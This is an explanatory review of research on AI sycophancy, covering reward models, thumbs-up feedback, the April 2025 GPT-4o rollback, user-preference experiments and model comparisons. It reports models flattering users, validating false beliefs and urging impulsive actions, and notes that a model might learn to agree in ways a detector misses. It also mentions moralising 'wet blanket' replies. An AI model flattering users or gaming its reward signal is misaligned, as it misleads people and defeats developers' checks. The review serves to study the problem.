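The earlier findings were also mixed. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model gave more biased feedback on users' work and repeated their mistakes more often. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human preference labels can't be its only source.

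A developer could counter the effect by subtracting points from answers that agree with a false belief. In the worked example, subtracting 0.20 would keep agreement at 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that such a penalty prevents the increase while changing the trained model as little as possible. But the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs, and a model might learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

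They also see their analysis as support for feedback from AI models or written rules, which might avoid annotators' biases. But such feedback can have the same problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading guides for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for supportiveness penalised answers that challenged the user's position. They then trained a small Llama model with guides that either emphasised or suppressed each of 20 values. For all 20, emphasising the value produced more inappropriate agreement than suppressing it, by about 3 percentage points on average. They had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and 20 values chosen at random had mixed effects.

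### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a noticeably more sycophantic version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and it reached everyone the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

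The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the clicks probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

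This could happen even if no individual signal began to favour flattery more than before. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 0.3 higher than a flattering answer, while users' clicks score the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and clicks have the rest, the correction leads by 0.14. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer leads by 0.02, and optimisation starts to favour flattery. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish the real weights.

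OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good. Its automated tests of behaviour found no problems, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so, like the new training signal, it would favour a model that had learned to win clicks by flattering people.

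Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive results from users over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them choose among several personalities. In its later account, the company said it would add tests for sycophancy, let problems with a model's personality block a release, take hands-on testing more seriously, and invite some users to try new versions early.

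The case is the closest thing to a public record of human approval making a released model more sycophantic. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report a test that removed the clicks while keeping the other changes, so it's unclear how much the clicks contributed.

### Enjoying agreement and failing to check it

A user who clicks thumbs-up on a flattering answer may have enjoyed it. A paid annotator judging a stranger's conversation has less reason to enjoy the flattery, but may lack the time or knowledge to notice that the answer is wrong. They might also choose the gentler answer because it looks kind.

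Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results suggest that users' enjoyment matters. Arena's visitors favoured answers that endorsed an invalid moral or interpersonal claim much more than Anthropic's crowdworkers did. As the stakes of a claim rose from low to high, the margin in favour of agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points on Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 among the crowdworkers. Arena's visitors usually bring their own questions, while the crowdworkers were playing a user. Other differences between the datasets could explain some of the contrast.

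But people can like a flattering answer even when it isn't about them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 804 people read about an invented conflict and an AI's response to it, and another 800 discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Both groups rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than the alternatives. The first group had to imagine being the person in the conflict, so a detached annotator might respond differently.

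The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More time and a search engine would help an annotator who can't tell whether an answer is true, but would do little for a user who wants to hear that an argument was their partner's fault.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. If a prompt contains a false belief, its writer probably shares it, so an answer that agrees with it will look correct to them. The conjecture is untested, but a requester could test it by having both the writer of each prompt and a stranger judge the same answers. Even with strangers as judges, some answers would still be hard to check.

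Ratings also depend on what people believe about the chatbot. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a personal conflict. Some saw a banner warning that it might validate them even when they were wrong, and that this could harm their relationships and well-being. They rated its answers slightly lower, by 0.14 standard deviations, but felt just as understood and remained about as convinced that they had been right. A similar warning beside the thumbs-up button might therefore make users a little less likely to reward flattery, although the study didn't collect thumbs-up clicks.

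*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, that might disempower people in ways they would regret. The conversations it flagged as moderate or severe had a higher rate of thumbs-up from users than the baseline. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the more disempowering response. Disempowerment is a broader problem than sycophancy, but these findings show that a thumbs-up can record satisfaction with an answer that serves the user badly.

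### Whether people prefer a sycophantic chatbot

Many PRISM participants asked for truthfulness when they described how an AI should behave. Recent experiments show that people don't necessarily choose the chatbot that challenges them.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots: one sycophantic, one neutral and one that questioned their views. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice. All three chatbots had the same instructions on tone, so a friendlier manner is unlikely to explain the whole result.

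But nearly half of the participants chose one of the other two, and making a model more flattering doesn't always make it more popular. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. One told it to put accuracy before agreement, two told it to be sycophantic, one more strongly than the other, and the fourth left its usual behaviour unchanged. They first challenged each version repeatedly on factual questions, then had 200 people each discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one version.

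| Version | Accuracy after repeated challenges | How people rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | Less respectful and satisfying than the other three |
| Usual behaviour | 59.6% | No significant difference from the sycophantic versions |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | No significant difference from usual behaviour |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | No significant difference from usual behaviour |

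On a five-point scale, people rated the accurate version 0.78 points lower than the usual one for respect and 0.64 points lower for satisfaction. A developer who trained on these ratings would move the model away from the accurate version but would have little reason to make it more sycophantic than the usual version. The usual version already sided with the user's stated view in 72% to 80% of cases on three tests where 50% would be neutral.

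Naveed and Fain did not separate tone from agreement, so people may have disliked how the accurate version disagreed with them more than the disagreement itself. They also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, and nobody in the study knowingly chose a false answer over a true one.

People's views can change when they notice the flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collected users' posts about ChatGPT. Some users valued its constant validation as support, while others became demotivated and doubted their own work after realising that its praise meant little. A thumbs-up given before they realised this would still count as approval in the training data.

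### How newer models score

Sycophancy varies widely between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, with 3,298 messages. The rate at which a model failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The messages were designed to invite agreement, so these rates don't show how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use.

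Adding a short profile of the user just before the message made all 14 models more sycophantic, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. OpenAI had suspected in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. The profile changes a model's answers without further training, so preference labels can't be the direct cause of this increase.

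The *Science* version of *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. A chatbot can also favour the user's side without openly flattering them. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an ordinary chatbot's first reply was 23.4 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration for one side of a decision if the user had said they were leaning towards that side.

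Developers can reduce sycophancy, though this sometimes makes other behaviour slightly worse. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 also gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which discourage, dismiss or moralise at the user.
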